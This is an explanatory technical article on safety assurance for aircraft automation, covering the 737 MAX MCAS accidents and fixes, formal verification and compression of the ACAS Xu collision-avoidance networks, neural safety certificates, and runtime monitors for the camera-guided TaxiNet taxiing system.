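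The horizontal stabiliser is the small wing at the tail. Tilting it trims the aircraft, so the pilot does not have to keep pushing or pulling the control column. The column moves the elevator, a smaller hinged surface at the stabiliser's rear edge. When the angle of attack passed a threshold with the flaps retracted and the autopilot off, MCAS tilted the stabiliser to push the nose down. The pilot then had to pull harder to hold the nose up, and the rules required this heavier pull. Once the angle of attack fell, MCAS reversed the movement.

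Like a safety filter, MCAS could move a powerful control surface without a command from the pilot, and it did so based on a sensor reading. It was not itself a safety filter, because it did not check whether the pilot's commands were dangerous.

### How the function grew

After the accidents, the FAA convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes how MCAS changed from relatively benign to much more aggressive. Boeing first designed it for tightening turns at high speed, and later adapted it to low-speed flight near a stall.

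The first version could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and it activated only when both the angle of attack and the load factor were high, as in a hard turn. For slow flight, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, because the stabiliser has less effect at low speed and must move further to produce the same change in feel. Boeing also removed the load-factor condition, because an aircraft can approach a stall slowly without any unusual g-force.

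MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so a full command now took about nine seconds instead of two. The load-factor condition in the first version had also served as a cross-check. Without it, a faulty angle-of-attack reading alone could trigger the second version in an ordinary climb. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

A pilot could interrupt MCAS with the electric trim switches on the control wheel. But releasing the switches reset the software, and if the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS issued a new command five seconds later. Each command moved the stabiliser by a set amount from its current position. For example, if a slow-flying aircraft has a sensor stuck at a high reading and the pilot reverses 1.5 degrees of each 2.5-degree command, the stabiliser ends each cycle 1 degree further nose-down and is 4 degrees out of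 position after four cycles. MCAS limited the size of each command but not the total movement, which could keep growing until the stabiliser reached its mechanical stops.

Pilots also could not stop MCAS with the natural response of pulling back on the column. On a 737, pulling back normally cuts off automatic nose-down trim, but MCAS had to bypass this cutoff because it was designed to act while the pilot was pulling. Pilots could still stop it completely with two cutout switches on the centre console, but these disconnected the stabiliser's motor, so the crew then had to trim the aircraft by turning a wheel by hand.

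To use those switches in time, the crew had to work out what was wrong, and few pilots knew that MCAS existed. JATR found that the description of MCAS had disappeared from the draft crew manual during certification. The FAA board that assessed pilot training was therefore not fully aware of the function either.

The aviation blog post *Flawed assumptions pave path to disaster* (Satcom Guru, 2019) points out that Boeing had classed an MCAS malfunction as "major", a less severe category than "hazardous". Certification guidance allows a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a hazardous one only about once in ten million. The lower classification depended on pilots correcting the malfunction promptly and gave little weight to the effects of repeated malfunctions.

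### Lion Air 610

Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a replacement angle-of-attack sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated. The sensor read about 21 degrees too high. It was the only source of data for MCAS on that flight, according to *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency.

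The aircraft had a similar problem on its previous flight. That crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, used the cutout switches and reached their destination. But their written report was incomplete, and maintenance staff did not correct the fault.

On Flight 610, the false reading activated the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and made the captain's and first officer's instruments disagree. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down. The captain trimmed it back up more than 20 times, but MCAS kept pushing it down. He then handed control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

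An alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed might have helped the crew. Boeing had intended the alert to be standard on every MAX, but it worked only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack gauge. Nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly to an MCAS malfunction, according to the Indonesian findings reported by Euronews (2019).

Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to adopt a revised procedure in which crews use the cutout switches. The agency had concluded from the flight before the crash that an average crew could diagnose and handle the fault, even without having heard of MCAS. This was weak evidence, because the one crew that succeeded had a third pilot present, and the next crew to face the same fault crashed.

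### Ethiopian 302

Four months later, on 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 left Addis Ababa. Soon after take-off, its left angle-of-attack sensor began reading almost 60 degrees higher than its right, and the stick shaker activated. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down twice. The pilots partly trimmed it back up and then used the cutout switches.

The switches stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser out of position. The engines were still at take-off thrust, and the aircraft was accelerating. Air pressure on the tail grows with the square of speed, so the trim wheel became harder to turn, and the crew could not correct the stabiliser by hand. They apparently restored power to the motor to use electric trim. MCAS then activated again, and the aircraft dived into the ground six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

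Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would immediately re-trim the aircraft to relieve heavy control forces. JATR found that the crews on the two flights did not respond this way, and that nobody had designed tests to examine how people would respond to MCAS. The US accident investigator, the NTSB, concluded that Boeing had not adequately accounted for the effect of multiple alerts on the flight deck. Boeing treated the stabiliser's movement as a single problem that a pilot would notice and correct, but on both flights the fault that triggered MCAS also produced warnings that drew the pilots' attention elsewhere.

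The false reading led to disaster because several weaknesses combined. If MCAS had compared both sensors, it would not have activated. If it had activated only once, the crew could probably have held the nose up with the column. Even repeated activations would have been easier to survive if each had moved the stabiliser only 0.6 degrees.

Auto GCAS on the F-16 also overrides the pilot, but it acts only in the last seconds before a predicted crash, and an unnecessary activation pulls the aircraft away from the ground. MCAS was available throughout manual flight with the flaps up, so a persistent sensor fault could trigger it repeatedly, and a false activation after take-off pushed the aircraft towards the ground.

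### What Boeing changed

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and cleared it to fly again in November 2020. The aircraft kept MCAS because Boeing had not offered a comparable replacement. The table summarises the main changes.

| Part of the design | Before the accidents | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | MCAS used one angle-of-attack sensor | MCAS compares two and shuts down if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time |
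| Repetition | A new command could follow five seconds after the pilot released the trim switches | MCAS activates once and cannot do so again until the angle of attack has fallen |
| Authority | Up to 2.5 degrees per command, with no limit on the total | Up to 2.5 degrees per event, with a further limit that preserves control through the column |
| Sensor alert | Available only with an optional gauge | Standard on every MAX |
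| Crew preparation | No description of MCAS in the crew manual | Revised emergency procedures and compulsory training |

Comparing two sensors can reveal a disagreement but not which reading is wrong, so the revised software disables MCAS for the rest of the flight when the readings disagree. This is sensible because the aircraft remains controllable without MCAS, and losing the function is much less dangerous than a false activation. Switching off would not be an acceptable response for a safeguard that the aircraft needed at that moment.

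The sensor readings on the two accident flights differed by far more than 5.5 degrees, so the comparison would have prevented both accident sequences. It would not detect a common-cause failure that made both sensors wrong by the same amount. MCAS also still relies on a single sensor if the aircraft detects an electrical failure in the other. The FAA accepted this because a second, independent failure on the same flight is extremely improbable and the other limits would restrict the resulting command.

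The FAA also required that safe flight no longer depend on how quickly a crew carried out an emergency procedure. Besides the problems with MCAS, engineers identified a very rare computer fault that could move the stabiliser and would have required the pilots to act promptly. To meet the requirement, Boeing had each of the aircraft's two flight control computers check the other's stabiliser commands and block erroneous ones.

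Software changes are often attractive because they seem quicker and cheaper than structural ones. For the 737 MAX, the FAA spent more than 60,000 hours on the review, and Boeing also had to reroute some wiring because the agency found that it violated separation rules.

### Requirements for later versions

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which the US Congress passed in 2020, required better documentation of safety assessments and closer evaluation of how crews interact with aircraft systems. On 20 October 2026, the MAX 10, the largest MAX, became the first airliner that the FAA certified under the full requirements. WBJB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026) reports that the FAA had cleared the smaller MAX 7 in August and that Boeing expects to begin delivering the MAX 10 in 2027.

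The FAA required changes to the MAX 10's flight controls, including an enhanced angle-of-attack sensor, before approving the aircraft, according to CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10, deliveries to commence* (2026). AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* reports that newly certificated 737s must have enhanced protection against false angle-of-attack data from October 2027, and existing MAX aircraft by October 2029. Both must also let pilots silence stall and overspeed warnings, which would help a crew dealing with a false alarm.

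The second deadline falls 11 years after the Lion Air crash. Boeing had delivered nearly 2,500 MAX aircraft by the end of September 2026, so upgrading them is a large task. The 2020 changes already protect these aircraft against the sequence that caused the accidents. The later changes address the false data itself, which can mislead pilots even when MCAS stays off.

### The choice, the design and the assessment

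The FAA's response mainly supports the view that Boeing executed an acceptable idea badly. The agency listed seven safety issues, including the reliance on a single sensor, the repeated commands and the excessive authority. Boeing corrected these three in software, and the FAA then allowed an aircraft with the same engines and basic shape to return to service. Indonesia's investigators looked beyond the design and listed nine contributing factors. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that they concluded Boeing had set the events in motion, but that the accident would not have happened without the other factors.

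The weaknesses survived certification because of how MCAS was assessed and reviewed, not because it was poorly executed. JATR found that Boeing had not consistently updated its safety assessments as MCAS grew, and that the documents submitted to the FAA never evaluated MCAS as a complete function. The FAA had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing employees and knew too little about MCAS to judge it independently.

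The rules for modified aircraft made the problem harder to notice because they focused review on the parts that had changed and the parts affected by those changes. Boeing had not changed the angle-of-attack sensors, so they fell outside that review. But with MCAS, a sensor fault that had previously produced false warnings could now move the stabiliser.

Sources disagree over whether the rules or their application failed. JATR found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the existing rules when they treated the MAX as a version of an older aircraft. *Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25*, a document published by the US Senate's commerce committee, argues that the original MCAS design broke the airworthiness rules. Both can be correct, because JATR's finding concerns the type of approval Boeing sought, while the document's argument concerns the design the FAA approved.

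The case against choosing an add-on is less direct. In its letter to the FAA, JATR said that designers should remove or reduce hazards through design and rely as little as possible on pilots to control them. It also recommended criteria for deciding when an old design can no longer support modern safety improvements and must change. But it did not say the MAX had reached that point, or that Boeing should have altered the plane's shape to avoid MCAS. Changing the airframe would have introduced its own risks, and the original problem occurred only in unusual flight conditions.

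The evidence therefore points mainly to flaws in the design of MCAS and in how Boeing and the FAA assessed it. Boeing's decision to keep the old airframe also contributed, because it encouraged both organisations to treat MCAS as a small modification to a familiar aircraft. When JATR reported in 2019, regulators had no criteria for deciding when such modifications were no longer enough.

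## ACAS Xu: proving a neural network safe and covering what cannot be proved

Boeing never gave the FAA an evaluation of MCAS as a complete function. For a small neural network, a computer can do much of such an evaluation by reasoning about every possible input instead of testing a sample. Researchers have often tried this on ACAS Xu, which tells an uncrewed aircraft when to turn away from another aircraft. Its developers stored its decisions in very large tables, and a team from Stanford University and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory later compressed the tables into small networks. The networks were an early prototype, and the certified system uses the tables.

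### From a table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu uses seven quantities. Five describe the encounter as seen from above: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The other two are the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the previous advisory. Once a second, the system issues one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means that no turn is necessary. The other four are weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turns to the left or right.

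The developers calculated these advisories by dynamic programming. They modelled an encounter as a series of steps with uncertain outcomes, penalised collisions and unnecessary alerts, and worked backwards to score every advisory in every state. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, report that the table of scores took up hundreds of gigabytes. Even when cut to 120 million states, it exceeded 2 GB. Older avionics computers would need a version smaller than about 120 MB, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

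Julian and colleagues trained networks to reproduce the scores. The usual training objective treats all errors in a score alike, but when two advisories have similar scores, even a small error can change which one ranks best. They therefore added a penalty for errors that made the best advisory look worse or another advisory look better. With this change, a network chose the same turn as the table in 90 to 94 percent of cases, up from 72 to 74 percent.

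A single network large enough to represent the whole table was slow to run, so the team split the table among smaller networks. The version that other researchers adopted has 45 networks, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine intervals of time until vertical separation is lost. Each network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 units and five outputs, for a total of 13,305 parameters. At four bytes per parameter, the 45 networks occupy 2.4 MB, about a thousandth of the table's size. Julian and colleagues found that the compressed system did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency in simulated encounters. They think this is because the network's scores vary smoothly, while the table's scores jump from one grid point to the next.

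### Searching every possible input

An engineer can check a table entry by entry. A network accepts any combination of values within its input ranges, so its inputs can't all be checked individually, but its structure allows exact reasoning. Each hidden unit, called a rectified linear unit (ReLU), computes a weighted sum x of its inputs and outputs max(0, x). The unit is active when x is positive and inactive otherwise. For any fixed choice of active and inactive units, the network reduces to a linear formula, whose largest value a computer can easily find. Answering a question about the network therefore becomes a search over which units are active.

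A network with one input and two hidden units is small enough to check by hand. Let the input x lie between −1 and 1, and let

a = max(0, x), b = max(0, −x), y = 2a + b.

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the output y never exceeds 2.5. The quickest method is to compute interval bounds by passing ranges through the network. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so this method bounds y between 0 and 3, which is too loose to prove the property. The bound is loose because it allows a and b to equal 1 at the same time, which no input can produce.

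The next step is to split the problem on the first unit:

- If the unit is active, x lies between 0 and 1. Then −x is not positive, so b is 0 and y = 2x, which is at most 2.
- If the unit is inactive, x lies between −1 and 0. Then a is 0 and y = −x, which is at most 1.

y does not exceed 2.5 in either case, so the property holds for every input. If the engineer had asked for y to stay below 1.5, the first case would have produced a counterexample, such as x = 0.9 with y = 1.8.

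This procedure, called branch and bound, computes a bound for each case, stops if the bound proves the property, and otherwise splits the case again. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and so 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of active and inactive units. Good bounds can rule out nearly all of them, because fixing one unit often settles others, as it did here, but this is not guaranteed. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

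Their program, also called Reluplex, delays splitting as long as possible. It extends the simplex algorithm (unrelated to the Simplex architecture), a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex treats each unit's input and output as separate variables. It finds values that satisfy the linear constraints, then repairs any unit whose output does not follow from its input. It splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to determine the state of all the others.

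### The 2017 results

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about two of the networks. No other solver answered more than three within four hours, while Reluplex answered each in 93 seconds or less. They then defined ten properties that a collision-avoidance system should have. The table gives the results for six of them.

| Property | Networks tested | Result | Computing time |
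|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 proofs |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (first of two versions) | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
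| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Stopped at the time limit |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

The other four properties held for every network tested. The proofs have a small gap because Reluplex uses ordinary rounded arithmetic. It monitors and corrects the accumulated error, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not strictly guarantee a correct answer.

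The second property failed on 35 networks because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, so they may continue a turn after the intruder is far away. The team judged this behaviour acceptable, so the fault was in the written property. A verifier can only check the properties it is given, and good collision avoidance is hard to describe as a list of separate input-output rules.

These results were impressive for 2017, since earlier dedicated tools could handle only a single layer of 10 to 20 hidden units. The results also made ACAS Xu a standard test for verification programs. But none of the ten properties is a guarantee that two aircraft will not collide.

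### Correct advisories that still lead to a collision

Each property concerns a single output of a single network. For example, the third in the table guarantees a turn when an intruder is directly ahead, but not that the aircraft turns the right way or that the network will not reverse the turn a second later. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that there was still no proof that the 45 networks prevent collisions from every starting position.

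Such a proof needs closed-loop verification, which covers the networks and the moving aircraft together. Bak and Tran (2022) attempted this in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, assuming that the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows each advisory immediately. These conditions are easier than those a real system would face. Bak and Tran define a collision as a horizontal distance below 500 feet while the aircraft have no vertical separation.

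Their method rounds the state of the encounter before it reaches the network. It rounds positions to 500-foot steps, so an intruder 12,310 feet ahead counts as 12,250 feet ahead. It also rounds speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees, which leaves a finite number of inputs. A program can then run the network on each input it needs without reasoning about ReLUs, so the method works for a network of any size or type.

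The program works backwards from the collisions because following every possible encounter forwards would take far too long. It divides the collision states into 1,267,200 groups. For each group, it calculates exactly where the two aircraft could have been one second earlier, given the last advisory. It then runs the networks on the rounded states in that region and keeps only the states in which a network would have issued that advisory. The program repeats these steps, going back one second at a time.

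If no earlier states remain, the rounded system can never reach that group of collisions. If the program reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, it has found a complete path from a valid start to a collision, because ACAS Xu is not yet active at that distance. The rounding could have caused this collision, so Bak and Tran replay the path with the original networks. If the collision does not happen in the replay, they use finer rounding and try again.

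The original networks caused collisions, and the program usually found one in less than a minute. In one encounter between a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, the networks ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft still collided. Bak and Tran suggest activating the system at a greater distance, or adding an advisory that tells the aircraft not to turn. Better advisories within the existing range might also have prevented the collision. At the lowest permitted speed of 100 feet per second, an aircraft in a strong turn moves 500 feet sideways in about 14 seconds, and even the fastest intruder needs more than 45 seconds to arrive from 10 nautical miles away.

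In another, more worrying encounter, the intruder was overtaking from behind, and the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path. The networks turned the aircraft back into that path, causing a collision that would not have happened without ACAS Xu.

A third collision involved an aircraft flying at 964 feet per second (571 knots), so the problem was not confined to slow aircraft. In a fourth, which took 159 seconds to develop, the intruder was fairly slow. A few seconds before impact, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Both values mean directly behind the aircraft, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the collision. If so, engineers could remove the cause by representing the direction in a form that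 does not jump and retraining the networks.

Random simulation, previously the main way of assessing the system, would probably have missed some of these cases. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters under the same favourable assumptions. With both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch averaged 17 collisions. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and were closing vertically, only about one batch in 14 contained a collision. In 150 million simulations at the same altitude, no aircraft that collided flew faster than 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second. Simulation is still useful for estimating how much a system reduces overall risk, but overall risk can fall even if the system causes some collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

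Bak and Tran proved that, under their assumptions, the system with rounding never causes a collision if the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (590 to 710 knots). The proof took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. It covers only part of the operating range, at speeds above those at which airliners normally cruise, and it failed when they tried 950 to 1,000 feet per second. It also requires the rounding step, so an operator who wanted the guarantee would have to install that step in the aircraft. This would be a modest redesign of the core controller to let a computer verify it.

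### Keeping the table where the network differs

The networks also depart from the table most often when it calls for a turn, which is when accuracy matters most. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the 45 networks with the certified tables. The networks matched 92 to 99 percent of the entries for "clear of conflict", but only 57 to 70 percent of those for turns. Some of the difference may arise because the networks learned from an older version of the tables. The tables in this comparison hold about 450 million states in total, far more than the 120 million in the table that Julian and colleagues described.

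In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, de Grancey and colleagues (2021) proposed combining the networks with an add-on that uses stored table entries wherever the networks might disagree with the table. They took the table as the definition of correct behaviour because standards bodies had already approved it.

To find where the fallback was necessary, they divided the space of encounters into small boxes whose corners are points in the table. A network passes in a box if it can produce only advisories that the table gives for that box. In about 87 percent of the boxes, the table gives only one advisory, so the network has to match it throughout the box. The other boxes lie on the borders between advisories, and there the network may produce any advisory the table gives for that box.

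A fast program based on bounds first checked the boxes in about 15 minutes. Reluplex and a similar exact solver then worked on the undecided boxes for 48 to 63 hours, depending on the network. The hard boxes were mainly those where the system orders a turn, because the advisories' scores are close together there.

During flight, a small module looks up which box the current encounter falls in. If the network passed verification in that box, the network gives the advisory. Otherwise, the module uses the stored part of the table. The module doesn't have to judge the network's advisory or predict where the aircraft will go, because the verifier already checked the network in each box before take-off.

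Damour and colleagues tested the design with both aircraft at the same altitude and fixed speeds of 438 and 414 feet per second, which gave 304,000 boxes. For the earlier prototype networks, the boxes that failed took up 974 kB. At 24 bytes per box, that is about 40,000 boxes, or 13 percent of the space tested. For each of two network designs that the team trained itself, the failed boxes took up only about 4 kB, or fewer than 200 boxes, which is under 0.1 percent of the space. The improvement came partly from encouraging the networks to memorise their training data. Developers normally avoid this, but the aim here was to reproduce a known table.

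These figures cover only a small part of the problem. Damour and colleagues argue that the speeds they chose are usually the worst case, and that the table gives similar advisories to slower aircraft. But several of the collisions Bak and Tran found involved two aircraft with very different speeds, a case this test leaves out. Boniol and colleagues, citing later work, put the memory for the networks and fallback at 65 MB or more for each previous advisory, even with one input held constant. That is far less than the 944 MB table they replace, but more than a hundred times the 0.5 MB for the networks alone.

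The fallback also protects only against differences between the network and the table. It does not guard against common-cause failures, because it uses the same sensor data as the network. If the table gives bad advice in some encounter, the hybrid will repeat it.

### Compressing the table exactly

Boniol and colleagues question whether the networks are necessary. They convert the tables into binary decision diagrams, which work like flow charts of yes-or-no questions about the digits of the input values. A diagram stores identical parts of the chart only once, which saves a lot of space because large regions of the ACAS Xu tables contain the same advisory.

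The resulting diagrams take up 1.8 to 2.8 MB for each previous advisory, compared with 944 MB for the table. All five together need about 12 MB. The team checked every entry in the table and confirmed that the diagrams give the same advisory for every stored state. The diagrams were also faster than the networks on small onboard computers, although both took less than a millisecond on average and ACAS Xu decides only once a second.

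The main limitation is that the diagrams store only the chosen advisory, not the scores. When ACAS Xu faces several intruders at once, it needs the scores because it combines them to find the best turn overall. Boniol and colleagues estimate that storing them would take about 15 more bits per state and make the diagrams much larger. For encounters with one intruder, however, redesigning the storage removes the compression error that the hybrid's fallback is meant to catch.

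An exact copy also lets engineers check the table itself. When Boniol and colleagues tested the ten Reluplex properties on the diagrams, the last property in the table above held, although the network had violated it, so the violation looks like a compression error. Four of the properties failed for some of the certified tables. One was the rule that a near intruder approaching from the left should produce a strong right turn, which failed when the last advisory had been a right turn. This doesn't contradict the 2017 proof, which covered that rule for one network only. Boniol and colleagues leave open whether engineers should correct the table or the rule when a certified table breaks a reasonable-looking safety rule.

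### Proving the backup instead of the controller

Verifying a large learned controller in closed loop is still difficult, but engineers can instead verify just the backup, as in the Simplex architecture. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* applies this idea using a small neural network as the certificate.

The certificate gives each state x a number V(x), and the states with V(x) ≤ 0 form the region it marks as safe. A verifier has to prove two statements for every state in that region:

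- The state itself breaks no safety limit.
- If the backup controller acts for one step, the next state x′ also has V(x′) ≤ 0.

Together these mean that once the system is inside the region, the backup can keep it safe forever. The filter predicts the state that the primary controller's action would lead to. If V is zero or less at that state, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, it uses the backup's action. The proof does not involve the primary controller, so that controller can be any size.

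For a newly trained certificate, one of the two statements is usually false in some states. The training method searches for whole regions of these states, retrains the certificate on samples from them, and calls an exact verifier when it finds no more. The verifier represents each ReLU by a variable that is 1 when the unit is active and 0 otherwise, and runs the same kind of search as in the hand-worked example.

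The next table gives average results for the five systems tested. "Share covered" is the percentage of states that lie inside the proved region, out of all the states from which the backup stays safe in simulation.

| System | State variables | Share covered | Total time | Exact verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 97% | 2 minutes | 3 seconds |
| Wheeled robot avoiding an obstacle | 3 | 95% | 21 minutes | 52 seconds |
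| Model racing car | 4 | 62% | 29 minutes | 9 seconds |
| Pole balanced on a moving cart | 4 | 45% | 33 minutes | 5 seconds |
| Three-jointed robot arm | 6 | 70% | 29 minutes | 70 seconds |

The certificates in these tests had two hidden layers of 32 units, about a fifth of the ReLUs in one ACAS Xu network. The verifier also had to handle the second network that approximates how the system moves. For the pendulum, verification still succeeded with a certificate of two layers of 64 units. An older training method failed to produce a certificate for the racing car within 150 minutes. These results are for one method and do not set a limit for the whole field, but they show a large gap between the systems it can verify and, say, a walking robot with dozens of state variables.

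A proved region that covers 45 percent of the usable states is still safe, but the filter intervenes in many situations where the backup could have recovered later. In simulated tests with the racing car, the filter intervened 58 percent of the time on average. The car completed all five runs without a collision, whereas the primary controller alone collided in every run. The team then put the filter on a real one-tenth-scale car, which drove around six obstacles on a track it had not been on before.

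The backup controller alone collided in four of the five simulated runs, even though it was the controller with the proof. These collisions do not necessarily contradict the proof, which applies only inside the certified region and assumes that the free space on either side of the car stays constant. On the simulated track, the free space changed as the car approached obstacles. The filter therefore also braked the car whenever it was about to leave the certified region or exceed its operating limits. The proof did not cover this braking rule, so the collision-free runs depended on both verified and unverified safeguards.

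## Camera-guided taxiing: what an independent monitor is worth

Engineers could check the ACAS Xu networks against a table of approved answers for every encounter, but no such table exists for a network that reads camera images. TaxiNet, an experimental neural network from Boeing, uses a forward-facing camera to estimate an aircraft's position on a runway or taxiway. Around 2020, Collins Aerospace and its partners in a DARPA programme used Boeing's taxiing system to test runtime assurance. They added monitors that find the aircraft's position in other ways, without proving the network itself correct.

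### From an image to a steering command

TaxiNet outputs the aircraft's cross-track error, which is its sideways distance from the centreline, and its heading error, which is the angle between its direction and the centreline. A conventional controller uses both to steer, so the network is only one part of the primary controller. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes an uncrewed aircraft with this arrangement, whose network had about 100 layers and more than two million parameters. Each image was 360 × 200 pixels in three colours, which gave the network 216,000 inputs, compared with five for an ACAS Xu network.

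Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) considers the same task at 25 knots (12.9 m/s) on a wet runway at dusk. At that speed, an aircraft pointing 3 degrees away from the line drifts sideways at 12.9 × sin 3°, or about 0.67 m/s. It drifts 1.5 m in a little over two seconds, which leaves little time to correct a mistake.

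*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) explains why trained networks lack the usual evidence for airborne software. DO-178C, the standard for such software, requires developers to show that a program meets its requirements and does nothing else. They do this partly by tracing code to requirements and measuring how much of the code their tests exercise. In a trained network, no line of code corresponds to a requirement such as "ignore shadows". Measuring coverage is also little help, because a single image exercises nearly all of the code.

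### Four monitors and three commands

A monitor can check a network's inputs, internal activity or outputs, or the behavior of the machine the network steers. Most monitors in Cofer's design check the aircraft's behavior by estimating its cross-track error without using the network.

| Monitor | Method | Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the aircraft's GPS velocity over time | Preferred source |
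| Computer vision | Finds the centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection | When GPS is unavailable or less accurate |
| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations | When both of the others are unavailable |
| Network confidence | Checks whether the image resembles the training data | To help the aircraft return to normal after an intervention |

GPS and inertial estimates drift because they add up small errors. A constant velocity error of 0.05 m/s becomes a position error of 1.5 m after 30 seconds. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² produces a position error of ½ × 0.01 × t², which reaches 1.5 m after about 17 seconds. The computer-vision estimate therefore resets the GPS position from time to time, and the inertial monitor starts from the best available GPS or vision estimate.

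A selector continually chooses the monitor with the most confident estimate. A contingency manager then uses that estimate to command the aircraft to taxi at normal speed, slow down or stop. The team generated both components from formal specifications, with proofs that the components meet those specifications. The proofs do not show that a monitor's confidence level is accurate.

The contingency manager checks both the aircraft's current position and where it would end up if it stopped. Suppose the aircraft brakes at 1.5 m/s² and keeps its 3-degree heading error while it stops. From 25 knots, it needs 55 m to stop and drifts 2.9 m sideways, so it exceeds the 1.5 m limit even if it starts on the centreline. From half that speed, it needs 14 m and drifts only 0.7 m. Slowing down also gives the network time to improve its estimate and the monitors time to reduce their uncertainty, which often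 makes a full stop unnecessary.

The team deliberately tested badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer at 16:00, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. Cofer reports that the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. He doesn't give the number of runs, so the tests show that the arrangement can work but not how often it would fail. The fault also favoured the monitors, because changes in lighting do not affect GPS.

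Cofer himself questions more generally whether engineers can always find monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. Taxiing makes this easier because the aircraft can stop and satellites provide a second way to locate it.

### Retraining the same network

Researchers at Berkeley, working with Boeing, took the other approach and changed TaxiNet itself. Boeing gave them an initial version without describing its training images. In a flight simulator, they varied conditions such as the time of day and the aircraft's starting position and direction, and used a program to search for combinations that made the aircraft stray from the centreline. In some of these failures, the aircraft left the runway. The researchers grouped the failures, ran further tests to confirm their causes, and used the results to retrain the network. Retraining eliminated several kinds of failure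 and improved the system's overall performance.

Training on afternoon images is the better remedy for a network that has only seen mornings, because it removes the fault, whereas the monitors would slow or stop the aircraft every afternoon. But the search could only find failures in conditions that the simulator could vary. The researchers stopped varying a tyre mark on the runway after experiments showed that it had a negligible effect. A real airport will have other marks, puddles and reflections that nobody thought to simulate, and a GPS position estimate is useful against all of them.

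### Analysing the loop without the images

Later studies examined how accurate the network has to be for the aircraft to stay on the taxiway. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) divides the aircraft's position and heading into a few ranges. It replaces the camera and network with the probabilities, for each true position, that the network picks the right range or one of the wrong ones. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. A program can then calculate the chance that the aircraft eventually leaves the taxiway.

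The results of such a model depend heavily on whether one error makes the next more likely. Suppose the network is wrong in 5 percent of images, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway if the network is wrong in the same direction in three images in a row. If the errors are independent, this happens in about 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, sequences of three images. But low sun can last for minutes, and if one wrong image is nearly always followed by another, the chance approaches 1 in 20. An analyst can include the lighting in the state of the Markov chain, but then needs to know how often each kind of lighting occurs and how the network performs in it.

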